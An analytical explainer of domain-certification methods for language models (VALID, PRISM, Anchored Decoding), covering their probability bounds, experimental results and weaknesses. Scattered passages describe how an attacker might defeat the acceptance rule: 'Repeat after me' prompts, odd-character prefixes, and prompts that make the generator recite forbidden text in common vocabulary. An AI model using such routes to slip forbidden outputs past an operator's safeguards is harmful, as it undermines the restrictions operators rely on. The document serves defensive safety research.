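The best ε is therefore the largest atomic limit over F. For an ordinary language model, nobody can prove a limit below 1, since some undiscovered prompt might make the model output the text with certainty.

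A useful system has very low atomic limits for forbidden answers and high ones for medical answers. Nobody can list every answer in F, so Emde and colleagues use a finite sample of off-topic answers instead and report the largest limit in that sample.

### Scoring an answer without its question

VALID's reference model scores the answer without the prompt. If it received the prompt, as the safe model does in the copyright methods, an attacker could write "Repeat after me" followed by a forbidden text, and the generator and the reference model might both give the copy almost the same high probability.

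Withholding the prompt from the reference model has a drawback even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a patient asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. The generator, which has the question as input, might give the word "metformin" a probability of one half when it comes up in the answer. The reference model, which has only its training data to separate metformin from other drugs, might give it 1 in 4,096. That word alone adds 11 bits to the log ratio of a proper answer. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for words that a good answer takes from its question, and the same higher threshold then applies to forbidden answers.

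### The algorithm and its proof

The operator sets a threshold k, in bits per token, and a maximum number of draws, T. For each prompt x the program does the following:

1. Draw an answer y from the generator and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)].
3. If the result is at most kN, return y.
4. Otherwise draw again, and abstain after T failures.

CP-k applies the same kind of test, but with one threshold for outputs of any length and no cap on the draws. With a threshold per token, the limit for capped redrawing becomes, for every prompt and every answer,

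M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

To prove it, fix a prompt and an answer. If the log ratio is above kN, the program never returns that answer and the limit holds trivially. If the log ratio is at most kN, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The program returns y on draw t only if it refused everything before and then drew y. Let φ be the probability that it refuses a single draw. The probability of returning y on draw t is then φ^(t−1) · L(y | x), and adding up the T draws gives

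M(y | x) = L(y | x) · (1 + φ + … + φ^(T−1)) ≤ T · L(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The last expression doesn't contain the prompt, and the proof makes no assumption about how G was trained. If the reference model were trained on the wrong data, the limit would still be valid, but it would be useless.

The same sum, 1 + φ + … + φ^(T−1), is the average number of draws the program makes, and φ^T is the probability that it abstains. If every medical question had the same 15 per cent chance of a refusal on each draw, five draws would leave fewer than one question in ten thousand unanswered. Emde and colleagues found a much smaller gain in their medical tests, where five draws roughly halved the false rejection rate for thresholds above 2. This suggests that refusals are concentrated on certain questions, for which nearly every answer fails. Ten draws weaken the guaranteed limit only tenfold, but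 extra draws don't help a generator set to give almost the same answer every time.

### Why the threshold is per token

A threshold per token puts long and short answers to the same test, but the limit itself still depends on length. If s is the reference model's average surprisal, meaning the average of −log₂ of its token probabilities, then

log₂ (limit) = N · (k − s) + log₂ T

An answer gets a strong certificate if its surprisal under the reference model averages more than k bits per token, and longer answers then get stronger certificates. For an answer of N = 20 tokens, with k = 5 and a single draw, the multiplier 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰.

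| Reference probability per token | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| G(y) | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| Limit on M(y given x) | 2⁻⁶⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2²⁰, about a million |
| Generator's average token probability above which the rule refuses | 2⁻³, or 0.125 | none |

The first limit is extremely tight. The second is vacuous, because no probability can exceed 1. In the second case the rule can't refuse the answer, because even if the generator were certain of every token, the log ratio would be 4 bits per token, which is under the threshold. The operator wants this for a good medical answer. But if a forbidden answer is written in words that medical texts also use, any prompt that makes the generator recite it will get it past the rule.

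The limit is weak for short forbidden answers, even when the reference model gives them low probability. At 8 bits of surprisal per token, the limit for a 5-token answer is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Since the domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the sample, one such answer can determine the threshold for the whole system. The next table gives the largest k that meets a chosen ε for forbidden answers of various lengths, assuming 8 bits of surprisal per token and a single draw.

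| Length in tokens | Largest k for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Largest k for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.68 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 6.34 | 4.68 |
| 20 | 7.17 | 6.34 |
| 40 | 7.58 | 7.17 |

A threshold of 1.36 bits would leave a medical answer almost no room for the words that it takes from the question.

### Three systems

Emde and colleagues built VALID for three domains. They trained each reference model from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture, so that it would contain no knowledge from outside its domain.

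| | Shakespeare | Computer-science news | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the domain | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the domain | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
| Reference model | 33.7 million parameters | 109.3 million parameters | 184 million parameters |
| Domain data | Shakespeare's plays | Computing groups from 20 Newsgroups | PubMedQA, about 200,000 questions with answers |
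| Off-topic test data | Film reviews, a language-inference dataset and an old Bible | The same, plus the other newsgroups | General-knowledge answers from SQuAD, without the medical topics |

Nearly 33 million of the Shakespeare model's parameters store its vocabulary, with 128 numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. That leaves only about a million to model the plays.

Each test text from the plays and the news has 256 tokens. The first half serves as the prompt and the second half as the answer. PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research. The researchers trained the medical reference model on this dataset, then on Llama's own responses to 100,000 of the questions, because in use it would have to score Llama's prose. All of this training took about two hours on eight H100 processors. An operator with a suitable collection of documents could easily do the same.

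### How tightly VALID restricts the generator

With k set to refuse 10 per cent of in-domain texts, at least 95 per cent of the off-topic texts in each of the three domains had an atomic limit below 10⁻¹⁰. Almost any model gives any particular passage of 128 tokens a very low probability, so these limits alone don't show how much VALID improves on the generator. Emde and colleagues therefore also report a constriction ratio, which is the generator's limit for an answer divided by VALID's limit for the same answer. The highest probability the generator could give the answer under any prompt is unknown, so they use its probability given the dataset's ordinary prompt. An attacker could find a prompt that makes the answer more likely, so the reported ratios understate the improvement.

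For off-topic answers in the medical test, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99 per cent had a ratio above 10^6.3, or about two million. With a single draw, the ratio is L(y | x) divided by 2^(kN) · G(y), which exceeds 1 exactly when the rule refuses the answer. At k = 5.35, the threshold that best separated the two groups, the rule refused 99 per cent of off-topic answers and 1 per cent of medical ones, with a median ratio of 10¹⁹.

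Those answers came from the datasets, but a deployed system has to judge what its own generator writes. Emde and colleagues also scored Llama's responses to the prompts. The table gives the constriction ratios for the 184-million-parameter reference model as powers of ten, so a negative number means the rule accepts the answer.

| Medical answers refused | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
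|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −198 | −10 | 43 |
| 5% | −42 | 18 | 162 |
| 10% | −8 | 33 | 229 |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 302 |
| 50% | 15 | 89 | 477 |

Generated answers are much harder to separate. At a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, the rule would have let through more than half of the off-topic answers, and even at 10 per cent it would have let through at least a tenth. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which introduces VALID's successor PRISM, reports a similar result for the released medical reference model. In a test with a wider mix of off-topic prompts, the model refused 9.4 per cent of the generated medical answers and accepted 9.5 per cent of the others. Those accepted answers don't contradict the theorem, which allows an answer through whenever the generator was unlikely enough to write it.

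A larger reference model helps up to a point. With 27 million parameters, the median ratio at a 10 per cent false rejection rate was 10²⁴. It rose to 10³⁵ with 60 million parameters and fell to 10³³ with 184 million. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest model had begun to overfit its limited medical data, although it still gave the best domain certificates.

### Choosing a certificate and paying for it

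An operator would normally choose an acceptable ε first and then find the threshold that achieves it. Emde and colleagues do this by taking the largest k at which every answer in the off-topic sample has a limit of at most ε. For the medical system, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ with a single draw results in a false rejection rate of 15 per cent, and tighter certificates result in higher rates.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of sample. Emde and colleagues removed SQuAD answers of fewer than 10 tokens because many of them could belong to either domain. "10 million people every year", for instance, could be a fact about geography or about a disease. The reason is sensible, but the filter also removes the answers for which the certificate is weakest. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues prepared SQuAD in the same way, removing medical topics and short answers cut it from 98,200 items to 5,800.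 The reported ε doesn't cover short answers, which a real chatbot can give.

In the newsgroup experiment, Emde and colleagues also replaced the largest value in the sample with the 99.99th percentile, so the published figure is not a true maximum. A few texts that just repeated a phrase, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", had the highest likelihoods under both models. Nobody would attack a chatbot to obtain such a text, so it arguably doesn't belong in the forbidden set.

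Differences in answer length can also make the method look worse than it is. SQuAD's answers tend to be shorter than PubMedQA's, which raises their limits and makes the two groups of certificates overlap. When Emde and colleagues resampled both datasets to have the same spread of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the certificates separated much better.

### Medical accuracy under a certificate

False rejections matter most when the rejected answer would have been correct. To measure this, Emde and colleagues devised PubMedQA@ε, a version of the PubMedQA benchmark that takes the certificate into account. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 items has a research question, some background, a verdict (yes, no or maybe) and a longer written answer. An item counts only if the unrestricted generator picks the right verdict and VALID's rule accepts the written answer from the dataset.

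The table sets their results beside those of Zhang, Qian and colleagues, who repeated the test with the released reference model.

| Certificate | Emde and colleagues | Share of correct items kept | Zhang, Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 100% | 72.5% |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 91% | 31.8% |
| ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 65% | 0.4% |

In the original test, the 10⁻⁵ certificate removes about one in eleven correct items, which many operators would accept. The stronger 10⁻¹⁰ certificate removes about one in three. In the repeat, the weaker certificate removes more than half of the correct items, and the stronger one removes practically all of them.

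The difference probably comes from the off-topic sample. Zhang, Qian and colleagues used a more varied collection, which included real and synthetic chatbot conversations as well as SQuAD, though their paper doesn't specify which answers determined ε in this test. One forbidden answer to which the reference model assigns a fairly high probability is enough to lower k for every medical question. In another of their tests, with off-topic conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, the system had to refuse over half of the legitimate medical answers before it could certify any ε below 1. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ therefore means little unless the operator also names the off-topic sample used to compute it.

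Even the original scores don't measure how often a certified chatbot would answer correctly. The rule is applied to the dataset's answer, but a real user would get one written by the generator, and the earlier table shows different results for generated answers.

The system did much worse when Emde and colleagues ran the same test on the medical and related subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 37.1 per cent at ε = 1 and 14.1 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The first figure is especially poor because a certificate of 1 guarantees nothing. The generator could answer more of the questions correctly, since a looser threshold gave a score of 65 per cent. But the reference model had been trained on medical research questions, and many exam questions were nearly as unfamiliar to it as the off-topic text. Emde and colleagues expect that training it on exam-style questions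 would help. VALID restricts the generator to text that resembles the reference model's training data, which can be much narrower than the subject an operator has in mind.

### Using the small model alone

A model trained only on medical text would stay on its subject without any acceptance rule, so the large generator is worth using only if it outperforms such a model. The reference model can't serve as the chatbot because it was trained to score answers without seeing the questions. Emde and colleagues therefore trained a second small model in the same way, but on questions and answers together.

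This comparison used an artificial task. Each text contained a random string of characters, a code for one of four operations, such as sorting or reverse sorting, and the result. The permitted domain was sorting whole numbers. The small model had three layers and was trained only on that domain, while the general model had six layers and was trained on all four operations. Both models were given the start of a text from the permitted domain and had to complete it correctly.

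| Characters of prompt | Small model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 60.3% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 91.1% |

The general model is clearly better even on the small model's own subject. Emde and colleagues present the result as a gap between the small model and VALID, but they measured the general model before any refusals, so VALID's own score could be lower. They didn't repeat the comparison on medical questions. A 184-million-parameter model trained from scratch would probably answer those badly, which is the argument for using VALID. But the operator's real alternative is a more carefully trained small medical model, which the experiment doesn't include.

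### One forbidden string or all of them

The project page of Emde and colleagues informally describes the certificate as an upper limit on the probability that the model gives an output outside its domain. The formal definition on the same page is weaker because it limits the probability of each forbidden output separately, while an operator cares about the total probability of all forbidden outputs.

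Even the 20-token answer with 2⁻⁸ per token and k = 5, for which the limit is 2⁻⁶⁰, can lose all its protection this way. If eight words were equally suitable at each position, the answer would have 2⁶⁰ versions. If each version had the same limit, their combined limit would be 1.

A better proof couldn't remove this problem, because a system can satisfy every atomic certificate and still give a forbidden answer every time. Suppose a prompt makes the generator choose evenly among the eight words at each position. Each version then has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, which makes its log ratio exactly 5 bits per token. The rule therefore accepts every version, and the user always gets one of them. Chatbots seldom vary their wording this much, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

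Length normalisation widens the gap because the multiplier grows with the answer's length. At k = 5, it is already 2¹⁰⁰ for a 20-token answer. To limit the total to one in a thousand, an operator would have to show that the reference model's total probability of producing a forbidden 20-token answer is below about 10⁻³³, which is too small to establish by sampling.

The second gap is that the domain certificate is based on a finite sample. An atomic certificate is exact, because the operator can compute the limit for any given text and that limit holds for every prompt. The domain certificate's ε is only the highest limit among the sampled texts, so a text outside the sample could exceed it. If a new forbidden answer comes from the same source as the n test answers, the chance that its limit exceeds ε is at most 1 in n + 1, or about 1 in 5,800 with 5,800 test answers. That bound covers further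 answers from SQuAD, but not a tax-fraud plan that an attacker wants from the chatbot, since such a plan wouldn't come from SQuAD.

### Does "once per year" follow?

Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator whose system handles 10 requests a second and who can tolerate one answer from the off-topic sample per year. For this operator, they recommend a certificate with an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

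Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year. If a particular forbidden answer has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on each request, it is expected to appear at most about 0.3 times a year, so the recommendation is sound and even a little cautious for a single string. With a sample of 1,000 forbidden strings, each under the same limit, the expected total could be as high as 315 a year. An operator would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹² to keep that total to at most one a year. The calculation gives no limit for forbidden answers outside the sample.

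These are worst cases, far from what ordinary traffic would produce. But a certificate is supposed to cover the worst case, and the example treats a limit on each forbidden string as a limit on the chance that any of them appears. The measured results also fall short of the target. Certifying at ε = 10⁻⁵ means rejecting 15 per cent of legitimate answers, and a single forbidden string could still appear about 3,000 times a year.

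*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) tries to directly bound the total probability of harmful answers to one fixed prompt, relying on a classifier or a human to recognise them. The simplest version draws many answers and computes a confidence interval from the number of harmful ones. If none of 1,000 answers is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.5 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to less than 10⁻⁹ would take over five billion draws with no harmful answers.

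Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower limit on the total probability of all harmful answers to a given prompt. A search program steers the generator towards harmful continuations and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Since the program finds only some of the harmful answers, the true total must be at least that high. The limit can prove that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. It also applies to only one prompt, and an attacker can use another. The operator in the example needs a guarantee that covers every prompt and every string at once, whereas VALID covers every prompt but only one string at a time.

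### The right answer to the wrong question

The prompt-blind reference model has another drawback, which Emde and colleagues illustrate with a chatbot for tax advice. A user asks how often a tax report is due, and the chatbot replies, "Once a year." Another user asks how often to shower and gets the same reply, which is now off the subject and terrible advice. The reference model gives the reply the same probability both times because it doesn't take the question into account. If the generator is also about equally likely to give that reply to both questions, the rule accepts both.

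The medical experiments can't show how common this is, because they exclude answers of fewer than 10 tokens. Emde and colleagues argue that such short replies are rare because modern chatbots are usually wordy. They also propose fine-tuning the generator to be as explicit as possible, so that it would answer, "You should take a shower once a year." The word "shower" is improbable in tax advice, so it should raise the ratio.

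The remedy is sensible, but under a per-token threshold, one odd word may not be enough to get an answer rejected. Suppose the explicit answer has nine tokens, each with a surprisal of 1 bit under the generator. Suppose also that under the reference model, "shower" has a surprisal of 14 bits and the other eight tokens have 4 bits each. The log ratio is then 46 − 9 = 37 bits, which is below the 45 bits allowed by a threshold of 5 bits per token. The rule accepts the answer because the ordinary words around "shower" bring the average down. The generator might have to name the subject several times, or the operator might have to lower k and refuse more good answers. Fine-tuning also can't guarantee that the generator will stay explicit when a user asks for a three-word reply.

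Letting the reference model read the question would solve the shower problem, but it would also let the attacker influence G. In PRISM, Zhang, Qian and colleagues do not show the reference model the prompt, and they list the same three-word answer among the problems PRISM leaves unsolved.

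## PRISM: what changes when the reference model knows more

A reference model trained from scratch has to learn both language and its subject from the operator's own documents. For VALID, that meant about 200,000 medical questions and answers, which is very little text for a language model, and many operators have less. Zhang, Qian and colleagues argue that such a model struggles to separate texts that share a style or vocabulary. In their tests, more data didn't reliably help. On answers written by the generator, AUROC rose from 0.948 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.966 with 15,000, but the released model, trained on all 200,000, scored 0.959.

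Medical vocabulary can mislead such a model. The researchers had Llama 3 disguise 100 maths problems as medical stories, for example as dosage calculations. VALID refused 86 of them, but only at a threshold where it also refused 17 per cent of genuine medical answers.

Their alternative, PRISM, keeps VALID's acceptance rule but starts from Llama 3.2 1B, a billion-parameter model pretrained on broad general text. Without further training, this model refused only 20 per cent of off-topic answers, and its AUROC of 0.286 was worse than guessing. Presumably it assigns tax advice nearly as high a probability as the generator does, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays low. The additional training therefore has to make off-topic text improbable again under the reference model.

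### Four training objectives

PRISM needs examples of both permitted and forbidden text. The permitted set has 20,000 medical answers from PubMedQA, a tenth of what VALID had. The forbidden set has about 20,000 answers on other subjects, drawn from SQuAD, real ChatGPT conversations and synthetic conversations that a larger Llama model wrote. The generator is Llama 3 8B, as in VALID's medical test, and the reference model still scores each answer without seeing the prompt.

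The simplest variant, PRISM-GA, uses gradient ascent. Training minimises

Loss = −(average of log G(y) over permitted answers) + (average of log G(y) over forbidden answers)

The first term is ordinary language-model training on medical answers. The second reverses that training on the forbidden ones and lowers their probability.

The second term has no floor, because a probability can keep shrinking towards zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that using gradient ascent to make a model forget pushes as hard on an answer it has already forgotten as on a new one, and that the model soon produces gibberish. This matters less for a reference model, which never generates text. The medical term also counteracts the damage, and Zhang, Qian and colleagues make only one pass through the data.

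PRISM-NPO keeps the medical term but replaces the second with a penalty that levels off. Let r be the forbidden answer's current probability divided by its probability before this training began. The penalty is the average over forbidden answers of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how soon the pressure fades. At r = 1, the penalty pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the push has dropped to about a five-hundredth of that once the answer is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than at the start. As β approaches zero, the method turns into gradient ascent.

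PRISM-DPO pairs each medical answer with a random off-topic one. It trains the model to raise the probability of the medical answer relative to the off-topic one, again measuring both against the model's starting probabilities.

PRISM-BC, the binary classifier, no longer predicts text at all. An added layer outputs one score s(y) for the entire answer, and the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into an estimated probability that the answer is medical. With z = 1 for permitted answers and z = 0 for forbidden ones, the standard loss is

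Loss = −average of [z · log σ(s(y)) + (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(s(y)))]

A confident mistake is therefore much worse than a hesitant one. σ(s) is the chance that a given text is medical, whereas G(y) is the chance that a model would write that text. An ordinary medical paragraph might have a σ(s) of 0.99 and a G(y) of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Known and unseen subjects

The first test used new off-topic answers from the same three sources as the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers each system refused, first for answers from the datasets and then for answers Llama 3 wrote to the same prompts.

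| Reference model | Off-topic, dataset | Medical, dataset | Off-topic, generated | Medical, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 19.6 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 96.4 | 4.1 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 92.4 | 2.7 | 90.5 | 9.4 |
| PRISM-GA | 96.8 | 1.6 | 97.6 | 3.1 |
| PRISM-NPO | 98.0 | 1.2 | 92.3 | 3.3 |
| PRISM-DPO | 97.5 | 1.6 | 95.0 | 5.8 |
| PRISM-BC | 100 | 0.1 | 98.5 | 8.6 |

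The classifier is almost perfect on dataset answers, but it refuses nearly as many generated medical answers as VALID does. PRISM-GA does better on generated answers, which are the more realistic test.

PRISM had an obvious advantage in this test because it had trained on thousands of answers from the same sources, while VALID had seen no off-topic text. But Zhang, Qian and colleagues used VALID's own reference model to remove medical conversations from the synthetic collection, which probably helped VALID by also removing some conversations it would have mistaken for medicine.

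The PRISM paper also tested the models on unseen material, using 1,000 non-medical conversations each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, another collection of real chats. PRISM-BC had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998, PRISM-GA had 0.996 on both, and the released VALID model had 0.970 and 0.993. Although these sources were new, PRISM had already trained on similar text from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. The test is therefore better evidence that PRISM can handle new users than that it can handle a new kind of forbidden text.

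The gap is much wider for certificates, which depend on the single worst answer in the off-topic sample. On the LMSYS conversations, VALID had to refuse more than half of medical answers to certify any ε below 1, while PRISM-GA had to refuse under 20 per cent and PRISM-BC under 5 per cent.

The detection rates may all be somewhat too high. Zhang, Qian and colleagues describe choosing a threshold on separate validation data, but their appendix lists different thresholds for the same model in different tests. VALID's threshold is 4.8 on dataset answers and 3.7 on generated ones. An operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what users will ask. AUROC isn't affected, since it is calculated across all thresholds.

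PRISM also makes two changes at once, starting its reference model with general knowledge and training it on forbidden examples. The experiments can't show how much each change contributes, because they include neither a pretrained model tuned on medical text alone nor a model trained from scratch with forbidden examples added.

### Deliberately false medical answers

To test whether a reference model with more knowledge would detect medical errors, Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and used Llama 3 to write convincing explanations for the false answers.

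| Reference model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 0.737 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.801 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 0.841 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.852 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.860 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.924 |

The untuned Llama model, which was useless at recognising off-topic text, beats both versions of VALID here. That supports the argument for pretraining. PRISM-GA does slightly worse than the untuned model, and the researchers suspect that gradient ascent damaged some of its factual knowledge.

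The classifier's lead is harder to interpret, because nobody trained it to recognise false medicine. Llama wrote the false explanations, and chatbots wrote about 70 per cent of PRISM's forbidden training examples. If the true answers in the test were the human-written ones from PubMedQA, the classifier could have scored well by recognising chatbot prose. That would also explain why it refuses 8.6 per cent of medical answers when Llama writes them and 0.1 per cent when they come from the dataset. A fairer test would have the same model write both the true and the false explanations.

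### Certified accuracy and the re-test of VALID

PRISM's most striking results come from PubMedQA@ε, the benchmark for accuracy under a certificate.

| System | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues reported | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, re-tested | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

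The unrestricted generator scored about the same in both studies (72.5 per cent in the re-test), so a weaker generator can't explain VALID's drop. The thresholds chosen for the detection tests can't explain it either, because the benchmark sets its own k for each ε, and both studies report results for a single draw.

That leaves the more varied off-topic sample as the most likely cause, but the PRISM paper doesn't specify which medical reference model the re-test used. Emde and colleagues released two, one trained on the dataset's answers and one trained further on Llama's.

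PRISM-GA's scores are very close to those Emde and colleagues originally reported for VALID, but PRISM-GA was probably tested on a harder sample, so the similar scores don't make the two methods equal. A harder sample also can't explain why PRISM-GA scored twice as high as VALID within the re-test. Training on similar off-topic answers could explain part of that difference, but the LMSYS results suggest that PRISM keeps an advantage on conversations from a new source.

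PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO detect off-topic answers well but do little better than VALID at ε = 10⁻⁵. The levelling-off that protects a model from collapse also keeps forbidden answers too probable for a strong certificate.

### A score that isn't a probability

The classifier loses almost nothing at either ε, which seems too good to be true. Its certificates are valid but mean less than a language model's.

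VALID's proof doesn't require the reference score to be a probability. Any positive score S(y) that doesn't depend on the prompt can take the place of G(y), and the limit becomes

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · S(y)

The score could come from a language model, a classifier or a table of random numbers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues don't explain how they convert the classifier's output into the rule's G(y), but any positive conversion would satisfy this inequality.

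The difference appears when an operator adds up the limits for a set of forbidden answers. A language model's probabilities for all possible answers total at most one, so the combined G of any set of forbidden answers can't exceed one. Classifier scores can add up to far more. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If a classifier scored each one at 10⁻³⁰, the scores would total 10⁷⁰, and the limit on the whole set would be meaningless.

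This loss matters less in practice because VALID's per-token multiplier usually makes its limit on a large set of answers useless anyway. PRISM-GA is still a proper language model whose probabilities add up to one, but the PRISM appendix lists a threshold of 149.2 bits per token for one test on maths questions, and multiplying by 2¹⁴⁹ for every token cancels any benefit from that. A better language model with a lower threshold could eventually provide a useful limit on the total, but a classifier can't unless someone finds a way to bound the sum of its scores.

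The same appendix gives the classifier a threshold of −1.1 in that test. If the reference model were a normalised probability distribution, a chatbot with a negative threshold would almost never answer. Summing the inequality over all ten-token answers shows that a single draw would produce an accepted ten-token answer with probability at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. Yet at this threshold the classifier accepted 99.9 per cent of the medical test answers. A normalised reference model could accept so many only if the generator assigned them low probability.

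Classifier scores also have no natural scale. Suppose the generator gives every token a probability of one half, and the base-2 logarithm of the score is 0 per token for medical answers and −10 for off-topic ones. The log ratios are then −1 and 9 bits per token, a threshold of 4 separates them, and the limit for a ten-token off-topic answer is 2⁻⁶⁰. Multiplying the log scores by ten changes the log ratios to −1 and 99, so a threshold of 49 separates them and the limit falls to 2⁻⁵¹⁰. The certificate looks much stronger, even though the classifier has no new information and the system makes the same decisions on these answers.

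Both limits in this example are true, but the smaller one is no evidence that the classifier would recognise a forbidden answer it hadn't seen. This probably explains why PRISM-BC has the same accuracy at both certificates. Tightening the certificate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ requires lowering the worst answer's limit by 16.6 bits, which is easy when the scores are spread widely enough.

Constriction ratios have the same weakness. PRISM's paper reports them as logarithms. On known off-topic dataset answers, the medians are 155 for the released VALID model, 3,217 for PRISM-BC and 14,997 for PRISM-GA. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues replaced the Llama reference model with the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, PRISM-GA's median rose to 25,831, but the share of medical answers it refused also rose, from 1.6 to 10.4 per cent. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 in PRISM-DPO raised the median from 48 to 892 with almost no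 change in overall detection. A higher ratio means a lower limit on the answers tested, but we can't use it to rank reference models by how well they recognise the domain.

### Ignorant or informed

VALID's reference model can't write a plan for tax fraud because its training text didn't cover the subject. PRISM's model was probably trained on a good deal of text about tax fraud and then learned to give such text a low score. Emde and colleagues discuss an attacker who gets the generator to begin its answer with a string of odd characters. VALID's reference model also takes those characters as input, and they might raise the probability it gives to whatever follows. Emde and colleagues expect the attack to fail because a model with no knowledge of bombs is very unlikely to assign much probability to coherent instructions for building one. That argument doesn't apply to a model that has the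 knowledge and has only learned to suppress it, and the PRISM experiments don't include such an attack.

Research on forgetting gives some reason for concern. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), medicine is the unwanted subject. The researchers trained models from scratch after removing the most medical fifth of the text, then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model that had read everything. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

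| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then suppression after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression after training added little. The third treatment used gradient ascent, as PRISM-GA does, but alternated it with ordinary training from the beginning, and its effect lasted twenty times as long as that of filtering alone. This suggests that knowledge suppressed late can remain easy to recover. A chatbot's users can't retrain its reference model, so they can't use this to attack PRISM directly, but an operator might revive the knowledge by updating the model on carelessly chosen documents.

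An informed model also depends on its forbidden examples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposed training detectors on one set of outliers and found that the training carried over to other kinds. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, dispute that this solves the problem. In their image experiments, the features that best separated one unfamiliar collection from the training pictures made detection worse on others. A classifier trained to tell medicine from general chat may likewise have no sound basis for scoring something that resembles neither.

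*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the benefits of pretraining without using examples of forbidden text. Three pretrained models convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a detector learns from about 40,000 safe texts how close together such texts normally lie. On one benchmark of offensive language, when set to catch 95 per cent of harmful texts, the detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe ones, compared with 75 per cent for the best competing system. The safe texts came from collections of instructions to chatbots, so the detector may have succeeded partly by recognising a different type of writing.

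Pretrained features also help only if they happen to separate the two kinds of text. Li and colleagues trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a detector using its features could hardly distinguish dogs from the permitted pictures (AUROC 0.537). The score from *Trust The Typical* isn't a probability of writing the text, so it would have the same problem as a classifier if an operator used it in VALID's rule.

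An operator can use both kinds of reference model. If the system accepts an answer only when it passes both VALID's test and PRISM's, both inequalities hold, and the stricter one applies to each answer. An attacker would then have to get past one model that was not trained on the forbidden material and another that has learned to recognise it. The combined system would also refuse more answers. At the thresholds used for generated answers, VALID refuses 9.4 per cent of medical answers and PRISM-GA 3.1 per cent, so together they would refuse between 9.4 and 12.5 per cent.

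## Anchored Decoding: a divergence budget spent token by token

VALID and PRISM judge an answer after the generator has finished it. Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues designed to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books, intervenes at each token. It blends the generator's probabilities with those of a reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, then samples from the blend. The operator sets a budget, measured in KL divergence, that limits how far the blend can move from the reference model's probabilities.

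### Blending two distributions

Let L and G be the generator's and the reference model's distributions over the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The program looks for the distribution P that is closest to the generator while staying within a budget of k_t bits from the reference model:

minimise D_KL(P‖L) subject to D_KL(P‖G) ≤ k_t

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. For each token v,

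P(v) = L(v)^w · G(v)^(1−w) / Z

where w is between 0 and 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the generator is already within the budget, w is 1 and the program uses the generator's distribution unchanged. If the budget is zero, w is 0 and the reference model writes the token alone. In all other cases, the program searches for the w that uses exactly the available budget. The KL version of CP-Δ uses the same formula with w fixed at one half.

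Suppose the generator has memorised a novel and only three words could come next.

| Next word | Generator, L | Reference, G | Blend, w = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's word | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| A good alternative | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| A dull word | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

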